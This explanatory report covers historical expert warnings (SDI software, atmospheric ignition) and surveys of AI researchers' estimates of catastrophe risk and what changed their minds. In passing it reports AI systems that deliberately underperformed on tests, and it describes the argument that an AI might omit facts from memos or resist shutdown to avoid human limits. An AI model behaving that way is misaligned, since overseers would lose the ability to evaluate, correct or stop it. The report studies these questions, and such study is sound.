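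Parnas (1985) published the eight short essays he had sent with his letter as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. They begin by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In most mechanical and electrical devices, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can test a device at a few points and trust it in between. A program has far too many distinct states for anyone to test them all, and one altered input can produce a completely different result. In practice, programs become reliable because people use them in realistic conditions and repair what breaks. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

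A missile shield would allow none of this. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. The attack might knock out some of the computers and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Nobody could rehearse the battle realistically, and it would end before anyone could correct a fault. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to be right, nobody could ever be confident that it was.

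Parnas also wrote an essay on why proofs of correctness would not make the Strategic Defense Initiative's software reliable. The gap Fetzer found between proofs and real computers would be wider here, because an enemy would choose the conditions the program had to handle.

Parnas's record made his warning hard to dismiss, and much stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had never before objected to defence research. He was also giving up $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

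Some of Parnas's fellow panellists thought he had quit too hastily. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported their view that the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them. They gave their considered reply that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The group, which included Richard Lipton, who had argued six years earlier that proofs would not make large programs trustworthy, concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be ready within several years, but only if the designers of the missile shield changed their approach.

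Contractors had proposed designs that relied on close coordination and treated the battle-management computing as an extra, at less than 5% of the total cost. The group called these designs deficient and wanted the satellites to fight in small battle groups that could act largely on their own. Close coordination, which would prevent two weapons from firing at the same target, improved performance by only about 20% and caused much of the difficulty. If the battle groups barely depended on one another, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole shield would perform.

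The group pointed out that nobody had ever tested a full nuclear attack either, yet military planners trusted the missiles. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly 80% of such missiles to work in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

Dividing the defense into independent battle groups is a good answer to Parnas if the groups would also fail independently. But satellites running the same program have the same bugs, and a decoy that fools one of them will probably fool the others. Suppose each of 100 battle groups has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 80 groups will work. If one shared fault would make them all fail, there is a 20% chance that none will work. Parnas had already noted that software for tolerating failures had succeeded only where the failures were rare, predictable and independent.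 The Eastport members proposed to simulate huge numbers of battles and to feed artificial data through the deployed system. This would catch some shared faults, though mainly those that appear in attacks the designers had imagined.

The disagreement was partly about the shield's purpose. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's aim, which required extremely high confidence. The Eastport members expected the first versions to be far from perfect, but thought a shield worthwhile if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Someone could accept all of Parnas's argument and still want an unreliable shield for that purpose, since Soviet planners could not have been sure it would fail.

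Parnas told a congressional committee that the software could fail catastrophically, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. His essays had reached the White House by September 1985, since the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985) lists them among the files of Jack Matlock, who advised the president on Soviet affairs. The listing doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. In a February 1986 memorandum, the programme's managers agreed that battle management might be the hardest part of the whole system, but they continued the research.

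The Clinton administration ended the initiative in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and concentrated on defenses against shorter-range missiles. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. The end of the Cold War, the cost and the state of the weapons technology would all have counted against the shield anyway, so it is hard to tell how much Parnas's argument contributed.

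### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists was discussing nuclear weapons at Berkeley when Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air and cause more fusion, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and discussed the danger with him at a lake in Michigan.

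Hans Bethe, an authority on nuclear reactions in stars, did the calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller had accepted this very quickly, and that Oppenheimer had accepted it as soon as he got back. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories recording that Compton still treated the warning as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work.

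The physicist Emil Konopinski later redid the calculation in detail and wrote it up with Teller and Cloyd Marvin in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. The report compares how fast hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Each fusion of two nuclei releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The gas loses energy because its fast electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the air without heating the next layer.

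Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It stayed above one at every temperature they considered, but it shrank as the temperature rose. Their abstract, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, gives a safety factor of only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which corresponds to a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees.

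The factor of 1.6 understates the margin of safety against destroying all life on Earth, because it comes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the calculation assumed they would fuse at every direct hit. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times below the temperature at which the factor reaches 1.6. In a very large fireball, the escaping X-rays would also collide with electrons and carry off more energy.

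A few months earlier, Bethe had given the public a simpler argument in *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?* (1946). He pointed out that the material around an atomic bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions must therefore be rarer in that material than in stars, which take billions of years to burn.

The physicists therefore had well-tested theory, a pessimistic calculation and a rough check from astronomy, and most of them could follow every step. Teller, who had raised the alarm, signed the report that dismissed it. He was not neutral, because he badly wanted to build fusion weapons, but the calculation did not depend on his word.

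The report's ending is less certain than its abstract. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein points to the last page, which mentions a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Wellerstein is also unsure whether the physicists had used exactly this reasoning before the first test, in July 1945.

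Experiments later supported them. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often such nuclei fuse, and the rate was lower than assumed. Some of the scientists making the measurements did not know what they were for. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

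People who had not worked through the calculation were harder to reassure. At the first test, James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, saw a flash so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who studied high pressures, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He wrote that to an outsider the case for taking even the slightest risk of this kind looked "exceedingly weak".

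Compton was the most senior doubter. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any calculation could have produced this figure, since LA-602 contains no probabilities. Bethe called the figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

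Kent was more interested in the threshold of three in a million, because physicists had recently had to decide how much risk was acceptable in particle colliders. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations, and nobody outside the Manhattan Project had a say in whether that was acceptable.

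Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, objects to how the physicists checked their answer. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and they had strong reasons to want a favourable result. Ord compares their work with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Ord argues that if they could make such a serious mistake in a calculation that took much longer, the chance of one in the ignition calculation was not negligible.

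The comparison with Castle Bravo is fair but imperfect. The Castle Bravo prediction was a best estimate, whereas the ignition calculation assumed the worst about fusion, so an ordinary error in the fusion rate would not have mattered. But a reaction that nobody had considered could have mattered, and Castle Bravo went wrong because of that kind of mistake. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 omitted the reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

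### Why the warnings fared differently

All three warnings came with an explicit mechanism, so having one cannot explain why experts responded to them differently. But a mechanism gave experts something specific to challenge. Skeptics of quantum computing could object that qubits are fragile, and Shor could answer them. Bethe could compare the heat a fireball gains with the heat it loses.

Whether experts could track a quantity probably mattered more. Cryptographers can follow error rates and the number of qubits an attack would need, and physicists could calculate the safety factor and later measure how often nitrogen fuses. Parnas had no comparable quantity, because no scale exists for how far to trust a program in a war that nobody has fought. The Eastport proposal to test the battle groups separately was in effect an attempt to create such a scale.

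Three chosen cases cannot establish a rule, and these were easy to choose because they left good records. Warnings that experts ignored, and that came to nothing, mostly leave no such records. The cases also differ in secrecy, the time available and how much politicians cared, and any of these differences might explain the results.

How much people had to give up to act on a warning may have mattered most. New encryption runs largely on existing computers, and an organisation that adopts it loses fairly little if no large quantum computer ever appears. To act on Parnas's conclusion, the government would have had to give up a programme the president had personally announced. If the calculation had not ruled out what Teller feared, the remedy would have been to stop work on the bomb during a war, while Germany might have been building one. Compton later insisted that he would have accepted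 Nazi rule rather than take that chance with humanity, but Bethe's answer meant he never had to choose.

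## How likely do AI experts think a catastrophe is, and how reliable are the figures?

Most figures for the risk of extinction from AI come from asking people, because nobody can track that risk the way cryptographers track the number of qubits an attack would need. When researchers who publish on AI estimate the chance that it will cause human extinction or something comparably bad, the median answer is usually 5%, but individual answers range from 0% to 100%.

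### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has the longest record of expert estimates, from surveys of authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. Respondents then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A different team surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 and found a median of 2%.

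The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey is the largest with published results. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 2,778 took part. Of those, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this optimistic group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. Researchers moved the date by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 round covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain these changes.

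The 2024 results seem never to have appeared. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, listed them as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for expert opinion. Those answers are now three years old and predate most of what current AI systems can do.

### How the wording changes the number

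In 2023 AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers cover more than extinction.

| Cause named in the question | People answering | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
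| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause the disaster, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general, yet its median is twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that different people had answered the two questions and that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers. If 47% of them answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%, so a difference of four points in opinion was enough to double the headline figure.

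People often repeated the higher figure, saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI. That claim rests on the 162 people who received that question in 2022. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin directed readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was not convinced by the claim. AI Impacts replies that the other respondents did not skip the subject, because it had randomly assigned them similar questions and nearly everyone answered one. This is a good defence of the 5% figure, which holds up across the different versions of the question, but a weaker defence of the 10% figure, which came from only one version.

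The choice between median and mean matters even more, because a worried minority can raise the mean a lot while barely affecting the median. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median answer is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. The 1,321 real answers to the first question in the table have the same median and mean, and Kauk reports that the middle 90% of them run from 0% to 70%. If the most worried of the five people moved from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would not change.

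Framing had a still larger effect on answers about timing. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are about 70 years apart.

In the most extreme case, members of the public with college degrees gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower under one wording than another. This happened in work connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting project. The people who gave the low estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents write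 5% when they mean something minuscule, since they would more naturally write 0% or 1%. It also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried the same examples and answer format on AI researchers.

Open questions are another way to avoid putting a number or a disaster into people's heads. A University College London team led by Cian O'Donovan used them in a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. AI Impacts criticises the survey's 4% response rate, against 15% for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, and its exclusion of a fifth of completed questionnaires. A more basic difficulty in comparing the two surveys is that open questions elicit what comes to mind first, and a researcher who would put extinction at 5% if asked might well write about misinformation or job losses instead.

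### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people every month and will continue until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions) and 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population.

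Panel members give probabilities for events that someone can later check, and explain their reasoning in writing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. AI Impacts cannot do this because it surveys a fresh sample each time.

Computer scientists and economists made similar forecasts about AI progress in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between the expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% or so that chance alone would produce. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, though.

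The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The threshold is over 800 million deaths, far short of extinction. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI.

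| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly. Experts attributed a median of 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

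All three groups also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate for the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it occurs, has an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. The causes they mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

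Combining the two scenarios into one overall figure requires knowing how likely experts think each one is. For example, if someone thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, ignoring anything in between, their estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). The panel's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But as titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the panel had predicted what percentage of its own members would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of events.

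A person's own probability for an outcome is easy to confuse with their prediction of how many panelists will choose it, and the two numbers can be quite different. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best prediction is then that 34% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%). At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The Institute corrected its report, but the correction can't recover what people believed when they answered.

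### Who answers

The estimates are much higher among people who work on preventing a catastrophe. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees beforehand for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

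People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so researchers who study AI risk would give high estimates whether or not the danger is real. Other AI researchers may give low estimates either way, since anyone who thinks the technology will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it.

An audience can be even more worried than the specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5%, while AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question. The attendees had chosen to come, and they picked from ranges of probability instead of writing a number. Field's survey of 111 experts may have had a milder problem with self-selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* acknowledges that people already interested in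 AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

The press more often quotes famous individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% for Paul Christiano and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, both longtime researchers on the problem, but notes that people who give such figures mean different things by "doom". These estimates show that informed people disagree widely, but averaging them would be pointless because people get onto such lists by being well known or having striking opinions.

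Kauk recently put the first question in the AI Impacts table to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates vary far less than people's, but they are not independent. The models probably learned their answers from what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, which might reflect greater ability or merely different training.

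### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question with five outcomes does make that assumption. But the three extinction questions ask only about future AI, and their medians were just as high.

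Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. That is true of two of the three extinction questions. The third specified loss of control as the cause and produced the highest median, so specifying a mechanism wouldn't necessarily make the answers less alarming.

Some critics also distrust the surveys' funding, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the group finds funding easily, has little reason to please anyone, and spends much of the money on paying respondents, to get a broader sample. The survey invitations describe the topic only as the future of AI progress.

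A more serious worry is that 85% of the people invited did not take part and may have had different views. Grace's best evidence against this is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety are not responsible for the result.

That does not account for people like Dietterich, who stayed away because they objected. Going by a tiny informal poll, Grace thinks they could make up something like 10% of non-respondents, though she considers that unlikely. In the 2023 round, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 10% of non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share among everyone invited would be about 53%, and the median would still be at least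 5%. The result is therefore fairly robust, but if objectors made up 20% of non-respondents, the share would fall to about 48% and the median would drop below 5%.

Dietterich's other objection, that most respondents probably don't analyze the risk carefully, is harder to answer. The survey does not ask them to justify their numbers. The evidence that clears the survey of bias also supports him, because people who can barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same 5% as everyone else, and their answers can hardly have come from analysis. Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but defends the surveys because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried. The surveys refute that claim by showing that concern is common among AI researchers, though opinions vary widely. However, the median of 5% is not a measured risk in the way that an engine failure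 rate is.

### Checking the forecasters

Nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction, but events have tested some of AI researchers' other predictions. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. By 2026 it had done both mathematical tasks. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. In November 2026 an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

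These misses matter because the panel's experts think a catastrophe is several times more likely if progress is rapid. Someone who shares that view and underestimated the speed should now raise their estimate of the risk, even if their opinion about how AI might cause harm hasn't changed. The misses do not prove that the risk estimates are too low, because progress in mathematics is not a measure of danger.

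Catastrophe forecasts will take much longer to test. If no AI disaster has killed a tenth of humanity by 2030, a person who gave it a 1% chance will have done only slightly better than one who gave it 10%, because the first thought there was a 99% chance of no such disaster and the second 90%. Smaller disasters offer a better test, and two groups of experts currently disagree about them. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for two years or more, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says they defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale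 damage to democracy or privacy.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within the five years would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower, perhaps much lower. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's figures imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (a quarter of 62%). The definitions differ, and the first group also counted political harm, but a gap this large should begin to close by 2031.

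## Which arguments and events have moved computer scientists?

In early 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Almost all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments, using the example of an AI that runs a company. One was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have reason to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, for instance by leaving awkward facts out of a memo that a human has to approve.

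Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Researchers were similarly split on the second argument.

Many objections were predictions about what developers would do. Researchers expected engineers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, companies to test systems before releasing them, and nobody to write an objective careless enough to cause a disaster. These predictions can be checked against events, and the one about companies testing their systems already looks weaker, since some models have deliberately underperformed on tests in laboratory experiments. Other researchers said that people also have conflicting aims, which limits how much worse AI could be. Seventeen thought human misuse of AI was the bigger danger.

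Researchers who accepted the arguments were also more likely to believe that AI able to do every human job would arrive one day. Three quarters of all the researchers said at some point in their conversation that it would. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, but 9 of them also gave a date. Gates's team checked four of those nine conversations and found that each person gave the date after saying it would never happen, which suggests that they changed their minds while talking.

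Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers interviewed whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their mind, so the share among all 97 is probably lower, and would be about a quarter if none of the others had. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work.

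The email had no question about which way their beliefs had moved. People who had never accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had, so some of them may have become more confident that the worry was mistaken. None of the thirteen researchers who had told Gates they might be interested in working on the problem reported doing anything new.

### Introductory readings

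Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 researchers with recent conference papers to rate eight written and recorded introductions from 1 to 7 for how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI* by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. It argues that systems often behave in new ways as they grow, so current systems are an incomplete guide to future problems. A talk by Joe Carlsmith about his work on power-seeking AI got the lowest ratings, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why modern AI might be hard to align was also unpopular.

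The researchers wanted evidence and preferred to hear from other AI researchers. Several disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. Steinhardt distinguishes between an engineering approach, which involves looking at problems in existing systems and asking which will get worse, and a philosophical one, which involves reasoning about very advanced systems with few details. The ratings suggest that his readers strongly preferred the engineering approach.

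The pilot cannot show why researchers preferred Steinhardt's posts. Carlsmith and Cotra wrote less technically than Steinhardt, but they were also more direct about the possibility of catastrophe, so readers may have objected to the claim rather than the style. A better test would present the same claim in both styles to different people. Everyone also read the pieces in a set order, so the early ones may have influenced reactions to the later ones. Gates and Burns had no control group and did not measure whether anyone's view of the risk changed, and a researcher could have enjoyed Steinhardt's posts because accepting them required little change of mind.

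### Does knowing more make people worry more?

People who work on AI safety often suspect that sceptics have never encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives some support to this. Severin Field received answers from 111 people, about a tenth of those invited. Two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

Of the whole group, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and a third for the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

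Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

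Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if worried people read more about what worries them. Safety researchers alone could account for much of the correlation, because they know the terms and chose their jobs partly out of concern. Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics.

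The survey also included an experiment, which gives more direct evidence about cause. Each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and answered the same questions before and after. One text was a warning by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook. Another was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast of the near future, and a third was an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Answers barely changed, whichever text people read.

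Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment would have missed a small effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also very different from knowing a field. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that hearing the case is enough to persuade sceptics. Gates's interviews suggest the same, since researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment thought the argument valid when Gates explained it.

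Agreement in Field's survey also depended heavily on the statement. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone can hold both views by thinking that the danger deserves attention but that the people who talk about it most exaggerate it.

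A further 42% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures, so these two answers are the most likely to have changed.

### Hinton and Bengio

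Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. They have similar expertise and have watched the same progress. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio became two of the most prominent people warning that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun remained skeptical.

Hinton had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. One thing that had impressed him was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He had long regarded that as a test of whether a machine really understood language.

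His other reason was an argument about hardware. Hinton had been trying to design computers that would work more like brains and use less power, and he came to think that digital machines had a decisive advantage. Thousands of copies of the same network can each train on different data, then combine what they have learned by averaging their connection strengths. People can share knowledge only by talking and writing, which is far slower. Engineers had known for years that networks could do this, but it worried Hinton only once the networks were good enough for the advantage to matter.

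Both reasons concern how capable AI will become, and a capable system could still be harmless. To explain why it might not be, Hinton argues that systems with almost any goal will seek control, and observes that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The exception he gives is a baby's control over its mother, and in 2025 he proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He was no less worried in September 2026, when he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

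Bengio also cited a demonstration, ChatGPT's command of language, which led him to cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI to between 5 and 20 years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. He had met the arguments about loss of control years earlier but says he did not take them seriously enough, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work. If his account is right, he did not find the arguments urgent until the technology made them hard to put off.

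Bengio has since changed what he works on. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. This is an attempt to break the argument's link between capability and danger. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### People the same evidence did not move

LeCun doubts that language models are on the way to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks a model of the physical world, cannot plan properly, and understands less about its surroundings than a cat does. He also thinks that the wish to dominate is a product of human evolution, and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in. On this view, a chatbot's ability to explain jokes is not much evidence of danger.

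Some of Yann LeCun's predictions have failed. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions like that. LeCun can reply that a model may answer correctly without understanding, but that reply makes his claim harder to test. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, so he has staked his career on the view that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI.

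The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the first part of LeCun's position, because they required long chains of reasoning that many people thought language models would never manage. They have little bearing on whether a capable machine would want power, so someone who shared his position could give up the first part and still think extinction very unlikely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely even less on limits to capability. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between what a system can do and how much power people give it. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly, because mistakes are expensive and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity did, which would leave time to find and fix problems. They want governments to prepare for many kinds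 of failure instead of acting on one forecast.

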